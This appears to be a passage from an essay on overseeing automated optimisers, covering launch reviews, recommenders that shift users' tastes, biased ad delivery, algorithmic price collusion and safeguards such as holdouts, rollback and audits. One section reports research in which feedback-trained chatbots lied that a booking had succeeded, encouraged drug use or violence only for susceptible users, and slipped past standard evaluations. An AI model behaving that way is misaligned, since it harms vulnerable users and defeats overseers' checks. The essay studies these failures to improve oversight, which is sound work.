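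If launch reviews protect users, reviewers should sometimes reject a variant that improved its main metric. Airbnb has published a related figure. Its software flags a test for discussion if the change may have harmed a metric that matters to another team. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that the software flags about 25 tests a month and that Airbnb eventually stops about five of them.

Reviewers allow about 80% of the flagged tests to go ahead. Many of the flags are probably false alarms, so this approval rate may be reasonable, though reviewers may also be too lenient. One of Airbnb's rules flags a test if a metric falls by more than a chosen threshold. Another requires the test to run until the standard error is below a certain fraction of that threshold, for example 0.8. When the standard error is at that limit, a harmless change has about an 11% chance of being flagged for each metric.

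Spotify's figure is much higher. Rydberg (2026) reports in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics get worse. But Rydberg also includes changes that failed to improve their main metric, or improved it too little to justify the added complexity, so we can't tell how many of the 42% were winners that reviewers rejected.

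The win rate in Spotify's *Beyond Winning* doesn't answer the question either. The rate is about 12% for the two parts of the company that run around 80% of its experiments. The paper counts an experiment as a win only if a main metric improved and no metric got significantly worse. A variant that increased listening but caused more crashes would therefore count as a regression, just like a variant that only did harm.

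Neither company's figures show how often reviewers reject a variant that improved its main metric and passed every guardrail. The GPT-4o update was close to such a case, because only the testers' impressions counted against it. That rate alone would not show whether the reviewers were right. To find out, a company could keep running some rejected variants that are not dangerous for a small group of users and compare the long-term results.

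### Welcome and unwelcome results

Reviewers may look harder for faults in results they dislike. In *When A/B tests tell you what you want to hear* (2026), Rydberg describes teams that accept favourable results but explain away unfavourable ones by saying that users resist change or that the sample was unrepresentative. He says most companies he has observed spend one to three years in this phase. Rydberg, who manages the testing software that Spotify sells, gives no data on how common the habit is, but such a habit would make reviews unreliable even when the reviewers are competent.

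Reviewers' expectations could affect which measurement faults they find. A 30% rise in revenue at Bing was large enough to make people suspicious. If a bug had raised revenue by only 1%, reviewers might have congratulated the team and shipped the change. At MSN, the larger display appeared to do worse than the team expected, which gave people a reason to investigate even without the warning about missing users. Automatic checks, such as the sample ratio mismatch test, are useful partly because they apply equally to good and bad results.

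Rydberg recommends investigating when test results and people's judgement disagree, and requiring less evidence to stop a harmful change than to declare a winner. Amazon once did the opposite. Greg Linden, who worked there, recalls on his blog (glinden, 2012) that pop-up ads won A/B tests because they raised short-term revenue. The ads stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that the ads were reducing customers' long-term happiness and Amazon's revenue.

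Reviewers may help more before a test starts. On average, 64% of Spotify's experiments produce a valid result clear enough to guide a decision, but the share ranges from 16% to 76% across teams. Spotify reports that adding reviewers can greatly affect this share, partly because people discuss and criticise ideas before testing them. It doesn't say how large the effect is, but the explanation is plausible. Before a test, reviewers can ask what the metric would miss without having to argue against a winning result.

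## Can an optimiser find a strategy that nobody would have approved?

Reviewers can reject a bad change only if they notice it. An optimiser may raise its reward through a strategy that nobody at the company listed as a variant or intended. It can change who uses the product or what they want, or treat one group worse because reaching them costs more. Two companies' optimisers can settle on an outcome that neither company chose. Researchers have observed unequal treatment on live advertising platforms, but the evidence for the other effects comes mostly from simulations.

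### Changing the users instead of the product

Suppose a news site has 1,000 keen readers who click on 10% of the articles they see, and 1,000 casual readers who click on 4%. If each reader sees one article a day, the site gets 140 clicks from 2,000 views, a rate of 7%. Its software then fills the page with articles that only keen readers like, and 800 casual readers stop visiting. The site now gets 108 clicks from 1,200 views. The click rate has risen to 9%, although the page is no better for anyone and the site has lost 32 clicks a day.

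Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study cases like this, in which an algorithm changes the people it learns from. The algorithm can drive some users away and also change what the others want. For example, people who have seen a false news story tend to find it more believable afterwards, which may make them more interested in similar stories. Such changes can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

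A short-sighted algorithm, which maximises only the reward from the current visit, should have no reason to change its users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when another process selects among several short-sighted algorithms. They used a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on that choice and its previous one:

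| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. In a recommender, cooperating would be like giving up a click today to make a user easier to please tomorrow. When the learners trained alone on their immediate reward, they almost always learned to defect, as intended.

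The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate often gets a higher score, so the outer loop copies it. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating even though none of them had looked ahead, because the outer loop compared their scores after the earlier sacrifices had produced their benefits.

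This happened even when the outer loop compared scores after every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so its current score already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The same correlation misled a short-sighted version of Q-learning, which has no outer loop and estimates the value of each choice from past rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

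Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in the topics it showed them, and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With 20 recommenders and a round of selection every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Selection increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers had built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen such changes, but not whether they occur on real news sites.

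An ordinary A/B test can also act as an outer loop. If each user stays on one version for weeks, that version benefits from any change it causes in its users, and reviewers then choose the version with the best score. YouTube's agents do something similar when they rank models trained on rewards that an agent wrote. A bandit that picks a version on each visit spreads the benefit across versions, because users changed by one version may see another next time. Krueger and colleagues tried to spread the benefit deliberately by rotating the learners among several copies of the environment. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but did not work well for the news recommender.

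### Recommenders that look ahead

Some companies train recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period, and a recommender can do this by changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, representing each user's tastes as a point on a circle. The users all began with similar tastes, but their choices were less random at certain other points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there.

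The researchers scored each recommender in several ways. The first column of figures below shows the value of the recommended items according to users' tastes at the time, which is what engagement measures. The next shows the value of the same items according to users' original tastes. The last uses the tastes that users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
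|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items it recommended would have been worthless to the same people at the start. A company that measured only engagement would have preferred the long-term recommender. The short-sighted recommender also changed people's tastes, but by less. Training the long-term recommender on all three scores greatly reduced the shift in tastes, but also reduced its engagement by 30%.

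Users' original tastes are a questionable standard because people often welcome a change in their tastes. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service would not want that counted as harm. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how tastes would change without a recommender, but a person who has to listen to random songs might give up on music.

A company would also have to estimate tastes, since it can observe only choices. The researchers trained a model to do this from past choices, and it correctly ranked the long-term recommender below the one trained on all three scores. But it estimated the long-term recommender's value by original tastes at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08, which made the shift look less serious than it was.

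### How much of this happens to real users?

The main objection to this work is that there is little evidence from deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They chose a simulation in which manipulating users would improve the optimiser's results, and they warn that this will not be true everywhere.

Some parts of the argument have better support. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which online content affected people's moods and beliefs. But there is no published measurement of how much reward a deployed recommender gains by changing people's tastes. This is hard to measure because a recommender that gets more clicks on cookery articles could have created an interest in cooking or found an existing one. A company could get some evidence by running two recommenders on separate groups for several months,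 then showing both groups the same random selection of articles. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders had probably affected what people wanted. Until someone publishes such results for large products, the simulations give good reason to look for the problem but little evidence of its size.

### Bad advice for the few who reward it

A language model can adapt its behaviour to each user without changing what anyone wants. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

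1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate its answers.
3. Training makes answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The new version of the chatbot starts the next round.

The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting situations. In one kind, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

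At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mix of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the susceptible users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

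A contextual bandit would do the same if its options included both kinds of advice, but the chatbot, like Composer, can produce the harmful option on its own.

Average results can make such behaviour look like progress. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of the chatbot both before and after an update, while approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 20% to 90%. Overall approval rises from 59.2% to 60.6%. An A/B test with about 20,000 users per variant would probably detect the difference, and the people reviewing the launch would see it as a gain. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations, each from a different user, would see two from susceptible users on average and have a 13% chance of seeing none.

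Standard tests did not help much either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which contain nothing like the users it had learned to treat differently.

The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in examples of safe answers, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced harm in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

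All the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that this hardly matters if training can exploit them even when they make up only 2% of users. They also cite a separate study with real raters, in which training on people's approval led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in a family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the models in today's leading products.

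OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was widespread, but they might take much longer to notice a model that behaved badly towards only one user in 50.

Feedback from users carries a particular risk here because the model has information about the person who will rate it, especially if it has a memory of past conversations. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

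### Job advertisements that reached fewer women

An optimiser can also treat people unequally because some cost more to reach than others. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. In each country, they asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. Men saw it 2.53 million times, 28% more than the 1.98 million times women did. Among people aged 35 to 44, men saw it 45% more often than women.

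The software does not appear to have learned from women's behaviour that they were less interested. Women clicked 3,507 times and men 3,570 times, even though women saw the advertisement 22% less often. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. The gap did not vary significantly with measures of women's education, employment or legal equality in each country.

The best explanation is competition from other advertisers. Facebook auctions each chance to show someone an ad, and it recommended higher bids for women, especially younger women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest this is because women control much household spending, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something.

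Suppose an advertiser will pay up to 20 cents per click. Clicks from men always cost 15 cents, while clicks from half the women cost 15 cents and clicks from the other half cost 30. The advertisement wins every auction for men but only half of those for women. The advertiser pays 15 cents per click for both, so the bill doesn't show that the advertisement reached a smaller share of women. In the real campaign, clicks from men and women each cost about 12 cents on average.

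The researchers could not randomise who saw the advertisement, so the explanation depends on the price data and on ruling out alternatives. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men, so the cause is less likely to be a peculiarity of Facebook's software.

Lambrecht and Tucker then tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected this because US law does not allow employment advertisements aimed at only one sex. Publishing Facebook's code might not have helped. They point out that regulators would have seen software that keeps advertisers' costs down, but nothing in it would have shown that women would see fewer job advertisements as a result.

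### Facebook's own choices

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements to find out what else affects who sees them. They confirmed that the budget does. When identical advertisements were aimed at the same audience, men made up more than 55% of the people reached at very low budgets, but less than 45% at high ones.

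The content mattered much more. Advertisements about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and advertisements about cosmetics could reach one over 90% female, although the researchers had asked for the same audience for both. To test whether people's clicks caused this difference, they made some pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook's software could still read the image. It delivered these advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture, so at least part of the difference came from the software's own predictions.

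People can't apply for jobs they never hear about, so who sees a job advertisement matters more than who sees one for cosmetics, where nobody is likely to object to a mostly female audience. In the most extreme cases Ali and colleagues found, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies an audience that was 75% Black. Housing advertisements also reached different racial groups depending on their content. The researchers tested only their own advertisements, so they can't say how large the differences are for job and housing advertisements in general.

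Facebook had already agreed, in a legal settlement, to stop advertisers from using age, gender and some kinds of location to target housing, employment and credit advertisements. This restriction makes it harder for an advertiser to exclude people deliberately, but it would not have prevented the results above, because the researchers used the same neutral targeting for every advertisement.

In 2022, Meta settled another case, brought by the US Department of Justice, by agreeing to change Facebook's delivery software itself. Its new system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested a similar change, in which platforms would let advertisers spread an advertisement evenly across groups.

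### Prices that nobody agreed on

The optimisers so far could produce a bad result alone. With prices, two algorithms can each do their job and still produce a result that harms customers. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms that each use a bandit algorithm to set a price. Each price is a variant and the reward is profit. Neither algorithm takes the other firm's price into account. If a firm charges p and its rival charges q, the firm sells:

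sales = 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

The simulation ignores production costs. If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge $0.40. A single owner of both firms would charge $0.80. A firm's profit at these prices is:

| | Rival charges $0.40 | Rival charges $0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges $0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Firm charges $0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, but the algorithms' data may never show this. Suppose these are the only two prices, sales have no random variation, and both firms use UCB1, which starts by trying each price once. If both firms try the prices in the same order, each records 0.144 for the low price and 0.192 for the high one. They then have the same data and the same formula, so they always choose the same price, and neither ever records the 0.240 it could earn by undercutting its rival.

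If the firms start with different prices, each records 0.240 for the low price and 0 for the high one. Their data are still identical, so they choose the same price as each other from the third period on. Each further trial then earns 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high price, so the average for the low price falls towards 0.144 and the average for the high price rises towards 0.192. Hansen and colleagues prove that, whichever prices the firms start with, the share of periods with the low price shrinks to zero.

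When sales vary randomly, the firms get different results and start to choose different prices, so they can learn that undercutting is profitable. In simulations with 91 possible prices and two million periods, the median final price was $0.47 when the signal was a tenth as strong as the noise, $0.64 when they were equally strong, and $0.75 when the signal was ten times as strong.

Randomness in the algorithm also keeps prices down. When both firms used epsilon-greedy and chose a random price 1% of the time, the final price was $0.41 or $0.42 at every level of noise. High prices therefore required predictable sales and algorithms with little randomness. The firms also changed their prices simultaneously, and Hansen and colleagues leave open what would happen if they didn't.

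Later studies disagree about when prices end up above competitive levels. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines simpler software that estimates demand from past sales and then sets the price that looks most profitable. It finds that prices can end up too high even if firms experiment independently. But it also cites two other 2026 studies in which independent experiments led to competitive prices, and prices stayed high only when the firms were linked in some way, such as by copying each other.

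*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses the objection that firms would have no reason to use such algorithms because they perform badly. In the example, a firm whose rival stays at $0.80 could earn a third more by charging about $0.53. But at $0.80 both firms already earn a third more than they would at the competitive price, so their managers may see nothing to fix. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may even have an incentive to keep using software that ignores competitors.

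Evidence from real markets is suggestive. Hansen and colleagues looked at 830 products on Amazon and found that the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely when demand seemed steadier. This fits their theory, but they didn't know the sellers' algorithms or costs. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites research in which margins rose by 9% to 28% after German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing. According to a study cited in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), pricing software raised margins only where a market had more than one station. This suggests weaker competition was the cause, because stations without rivals would also have gained if the software had simply provided better information about customers. The data don't show which feature of the algorithms was responsible.

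Much of the research on pricing algorithms studies Q-learning, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. Language-model agents may become a more practical concern. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites experiments in which language models also reached high prices and in which small changes to their prompts greatly altered the result.

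The law may not cover these cases. *Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion requires an agreement in the United States. The two firms in the simulation have none. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes a proposal to ban algorithms that set prices in response to competitors' prices. The ban would not affect these bandits, because they do not use competitors' prices.

### Consent when software designs the experiment

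People who plan an A/B test can ask beforehand whether each version is acceptable, but they can't when software invents the versions or decides who sees them. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) call this autonomous experimentation and apply three principles from research ethics to it: protect users' autonomy, minimise the risk to them and distribute that risk fairly. They consider the subject urgent because such systems could affect transport and healthcare as well as websites. Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, a project page by some of the same researchers, notes that there has been little public debate about how these experiments work or whom they affect.

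Meaningful consent is hard to obtain. In a medical trial, doctors can tell patients which treatments they might receive and when the trial will end. Cursor could not tell its customers what the next version of Composer would do, because training had not yet produced it, and the training has no planned end. A company could still explain the process, including what it rewards, what limits it sets and how to opt out. Customers would be agreeing to a method of choosing versions without knowing what those versions would be.

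In a 2015 post in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research*, a legal scholar argues that people worry too much about experiments. A company that gives everyone an untested product also exposes them to risk without consent, and learns less from it. The scholar calls objecting only to the experiment the "A/B illusion". The argument is convincing when the company would willingly give either version to everyone. It doesn't justify an experiment that includes a version no responsible person would choose, such as a chatbot that encourages a dependent user to take drugs.

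Exploration can also distribute risk unfairly, because it can burden small groups more. Suppose a contextual bandit learns separately about two groups of users and has to show each group a poor option 1,000 times before it can rule the option out. This affects 1% of visits in a group that makes 100,000 visits, but 20% in a group that makes 5,000. Exploring less would spare the smaller group some bad experiences, but the software might then give its members whatever the majority prefers because it never learned what suits them.

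A limit on average harm also doesn't control how the risk is distributed among users. If a guardrail allows the share of users harmed to rise by one percentage point, an update could harm half of a group that makes up 2% of users and still stay within the limit.

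## What can replace the inspection of every change?

YouTube's agents run roughly 100 experiments a week. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 50 hours a week, somewhat more than a full-time job, which Google could staff. Meta's search agents tested 1,097 changes in 31 days. At the same rate, reviewing them would have taken about 550 hours, or the full-time work of three people. Li and colleagues report that an engineer instead checked that the accumulated changes in the final model made sense together, and the team then ran an A/B test of that model.

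Reviewing experiments one by one is therefore laborious but possible, whereas people cannot review every choice made by a policy that chooses separately for each user. MSN's home page received thousands of requests a second. Even at 1,000 a second, if a reviewer needed ten seconds to judge whether an article suited a reader, 10,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Reading the policy itself would not help much, because it is a long list of weights that changes every five minutes.

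Companies can instead set limits before the algorithm starts, run automatic tests on what it produces, or ask people to examine only part of the results.

### Approving the options and overriding the choice

The simplest limit is a list of approved options. MSN's editors selected a few dozen articles, and the algorithm could show only those. Outbrain also limits how its software combines approved options. Its feeds consist of cards, each with a set of recommendations. Abensur and colleagues give examples of rules that forbid too many cards of one type in a row or require a certain type near the top. The software shows the highest-scoring card that the rules allow.

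Approving a menu doesn't control who sees each option or how often. An editor might approve an article about dieting, but not a policy that shows one every day to a reader with an eating disorder. The job advertisements that reached fewer women had the same problem, since people objected to who saw them and not to the advertisements themselves. And a company can't approve a menu for a model like Composer, which writes its own options.

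An editorial lock lets a person overrule the algorithm in one place. When there is breaking news, MSN's editors can lock an article at the top of the page, and the algorithm won't change that position. The editors don't need to understand the algorithm's policy to do this. But a lock helps only when an editor knows about a problem, so it can't correct a poor choice that the algorithm makes for a few readers and no editor sees.

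Locks can also corrupt the training data. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by logging the algorithm's own choice at the time of the decision. A company also has to keep clicks on the locked article from counting as clicks on the article the algorithm chose.

### Conservative bandits

A hard constraint is a limit that code enforces regardless of which option the algorithm selects. In AutoLR, for example, fixed code discards any change that breaches a guardrail. A bandit needs a different kind of limit because it has to try options before anyone knows how good they are.

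Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue. Let μ₀ be the average reward from the existing version, α the share the company is willing to lose, and μ(s) the average reward from the version that visitor s sees. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm keeps this true at every point in the test:

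μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t

The algorithm keeps a budget, which is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. For each visitor, it takes these steps:

1. Choose the version that an ordinary UCB algorithm would show.
2. Calculate a cautious estimate of the budget after showing it, using the lowest plausible reward for each new version.
3. If the estimate is zero or more, show that version. Otherwise, show the existing one, which adds to the budget.

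Suppose the shop's old page converts at 5% and the limit is 10%. Each visitor to the old page adds 0.005 purchases to the budget. At first the algorithm has to assume that the new page might sell nothing, so each visitor to it uses up 0.045. The algorithm can therefore send one visitor to the new page for every nine it sends to the old one. Once the data show that the new page converts at 4% or more, it can get half the traffic. Once they show at least 4.5%, the budget no longer restricts the new page's share.

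A company could get the same initial protection by sending only 10% of visitors to the new page. A conservative bandit has the advantage of raising this share automatically as the evidence improves, but that can take a long time when purchases are rare. With the paper's simplest confidence bounds, which suit many kinds of reward, the algorithm could not rule out a conversion rate of zero until about 27,000 people had seen the new page. At 10% of the shop's traffic, that would take more than two months. Bounds designed for yes-or-no outcomes would be faster.

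The guarantee also adds regret. In the worst case, the extra regret is inversely proportional to α, so a limit of 5% adds twice as much as a limit of 10%. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can entirely avoid this kind of extra regret. In their simulations, the conservative algorithm eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

The limit applies to the total since the test began, which makes it weaker than it sounds. After 30 days on the old page, the shop could lose 600 purchases without breaking the guarantee, which is enough to send every visitor for three days to a page that sold nothing. A manager who needs steady income would have to add a daily limit.

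The guarantee is also limited to average rewards, and actual sales vary by chance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the harder case where each choice affects later rewards. It warns that an algorithm can satisfy a limit on average performance and still do badly in an individual run.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to policies that choose for each user, but the constraint still applies to the total reward from all users. If a group of customers makes 5% of the purchases, a policy could lose all of those purchases and stay within a 10% limit. The constraint also protects only the reward. If the reward is clicks, it limits the loss of clicks but doesn't prevent the policy from choosing clickbait.

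### Checking a policy before users see it

Software can use off-policy evaluation to reject a bad policy before deployment. Cursor similarly runs each new version of Composer through a set of evaluations.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea by replaying a day of MSN's data. Their software compared the learned policy with three rules, which always showed the first, second or third article in the editors' order. It updated its estimate of each policy's performance within about ten seconds of a visit. The estimates varied widely at first, but the learned policy overtook the editors' first choice after about 65,000 visits and was 42% ahead by the end of the day.

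At 1,000 visits a second, MSN collects 65,000 visits in about a minute, so such checks could keep up with a new policy every five minutes. Complex, with 35,000 events a day, would need almost two days to collect that many. A small site therefore can't check frequent updates this way with much confidence.

These checks use the same logs and usually the same reward as the algorithm, so they miss the same problems it does. If the software records clicks wrongly, the estimate will be wrong too. If a policy gets more clicks today but makes readers less likely to return next month, the log of today's clicks won't show it. An average can also hide harm to a small group unless someone calculates the estimate for that group separately.

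### Staged release with automatic rollback

Square showed a redesigned page to 5% of visitors before anyone else. A staged release like this can also run without a person at each stage. Software monitors the guardrail metrics and restores the old version if any of them falls too far.

This works very well for serious faults. If the shop sends 5% of its traffic to a new page, 200 people see it each day and about ten should buy something. If the payment button is broken, nobody buys. A working page would have no sales on fewer than one day in 28,000, so the software can safely withdraw the page that evening.

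It works poorly for small losses. If the new page converts at 4.5% instead of 5%, the shop would need almost 80 days at that level of traffic to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few companies would wait that long before moving to the next stage.

Rollback also depends on having the right metric. It would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. It also cannot undo the harm to a user who has already acted on bad advice.

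Releasing a learning system to a small share of traffic also slows its learning. Abensur and colleagues call it counterproductive to start a bandit this way. Outbrain's algorithm had mostly settled after two days, but with 1% of that traffic it would take about 200 days to receive the same number of visits. A company can first train the policy on stored logs and then release it in stages, but that tests only the finished policy, not how the algorithm will behave as it keeps learning.

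The other task is deciding which version to restore. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rolling back a policy that does much worse than the previous best one would have done. The comparison has to be with a fixed version or the best previous one, because small losses can accumulate if each version is compared only with the one before it, as they could in LinkedIn's repeated tuning.

Undoing a single change is difficult when later changes depend on it. Meta's search agents save each accepted change separately, so engineers can rebuild the model step by step. The agents once removed a change to the network after 18 later experiments showed that it was harmful. However, Li and colleagues warn that the agents don't correct their mistakes consistently.

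### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of users who stay on an older or unoptimised version for a long time. It can reveal harm that appears only after months or that comes from many changes together. For example, if Amazon had kept 5% of its customers free of pop-up ads, it could have compared how much the two groups bought over the following year.

MSN's policies went out of date within two days, so a comparison with readers left on an older, frozen policy would mostly measure the effect of that policy being out of date. A simple rule that stays current, such as the editors' order, is a better baseline.

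The company could also give the holdout group an algorithm that keeps learning but uses the old reward. Each algorithm must then learn only from its own users' data, as Outbrain ensures in its A/B tests. Otherwise the old algorithm would learn some of the new one's behavior from the shared data, and the two groups would become more alike.

Holdouts are slow and miss harm that affects everyone equally. If an optimiser encourages publishers to write more clickbait, readers in the holdout group will also see it. The holdout may also contain too few members of a small user group for a reliable comparison. If the optimiser is rewarded for clicks, comparing only clicks will just confirm that it increases them, so the company needs to compare something outside the reward, such as renewals, complaints or survey answers.

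### Reading a sample

People can review a random sample of what the system does and notice problems that no metric measures. The testers who thought the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off were doing an informal version of this.

Reviewers need a larger sample to find rarer problems. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in a share q of its conversations, a reviewer has to read about 3/q conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. For a problem in 2% of conversations, that means reading 149, which takes about five hours at two minutes each. For a problem in one conversation out of 1,000, it means reading almost 3,000, which takes about 100 hours.

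Reviewers can improve these odds by not sampling completely at random. They could read extra conversations with users who seem vulnerable, or give the old and new models the same messages and read the answers that differ most. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained gave ordinary users good advice, so a reviewer would have had to look specifically at conversations with susceptible users.

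Some harms don't appear in any single output. When a woman isn't shown a job advertisement, there is no output for an auditor to inspect, and an article that slightly changes someone's tastes looks like any other article. Auditors can find unequal delivery only by comparing how many people in each group were shown the advertisement.

### Reserving people for the reward

Another approach is to let software change almost everything except its objective. At Meta, search agents ran without waiting for approval, while engineers kept control of the objective. This mattered because people, not the agents, discovered that the original objective gave too much weight to easy predictions. Li and colleagues expect engineers to spend less time running experiments and more time setting objectives, diagnosing failures and deciding what to deploy.

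Reviewing changes to the reward takes little time because there are few of them. Only two of the nine improvements at YouTube changed the reward. A reward is also easier to read than a policy, since it may be a formula of a few lines. For the multiplier that YouTube's agent added, a reviewer could ask what it measures, who might lose from it and how someone could raise it without helping users. Wang and colleagues don't describe any such review before a new reward reaches live users.

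A review of the reward should cover which outcomes count, how long the software waits for them, which records it removes and how it combines different signals. Reviewing only the formula is not enough, because the fault behind Composer's broken tool calls was in a data filter. Even with a full review, people can choose a bad objective, as Cursor's staff did with a reward that gave the model too much incentive to ask clarifying questions.

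### Which failures each substitute can catch

The table compares the substitutes on four kinds of failure. The entries assume that a company uses each one alone.

| Substitute | Broken measurement | Slow harm | Harm to a small group | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved menu | No | No | Only if an option is obviously harmful | Limits the damage |
| Editorial lock | No | No | Only if an editor notices | Limits the damage in one place |
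| Conservative bandit | No | Only if it lowers the reward | No | No |
| Off-policy check | No | No | If analysts check that group | Only if the logs include another measure |
| Staged release and rollback | Large faults, if an independent metric falls | No | Rarely | Only if a guardrail covers it |
| Holdout group | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the group is large enough | If the company compares other measures |
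| Sampled audit | Sometimes | Rarely | If the sample includes enough cases | Often, if the outputs look bad |
| Approval of reward changes | If the review covers the data | If reviewers foresee it | If reviewers foresee it | Often, but reviewers can be wrong |

Broken measurement is the hardest failure for these methods to detect because most of them use the same data as the optimiser. So a company also needs automatic data checks, such as the test for sample ratio mismatch.

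A reasonable combination would use rollback for sudden faults, a holdout for slow harm, a weekly audit aimed at small groups, and human approval of the reward. If the audit takes five hours and the reward rarely changes, this would take far less time than the 50 hours needed to review every experiment. People could then investigate exceptions. At Spotify, for example, the testing software sends a winning variant to reviewers if it harms a guardrail metric.

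### Rules that approve a range of change in advance

Regulators face the same capacity problem when software changes after they have approved it. In the United States, a company that sells a medical device usually needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

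The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, published in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks

Suppose software finds possible tumours on lung scans. A plan might let the company retrain it for new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a separate set of test scans. The plan would not cover an update that made the software recommend treatment, because that would be a new use.

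This is stricter than approving MSN's learning process based on its average results. The company has to say what will change, how it will test each change and what result will stop the release. But the plan protects patients only from problems its tests can measure. If the test set contains few scans from young patients, the software could get worse for them and still pass.

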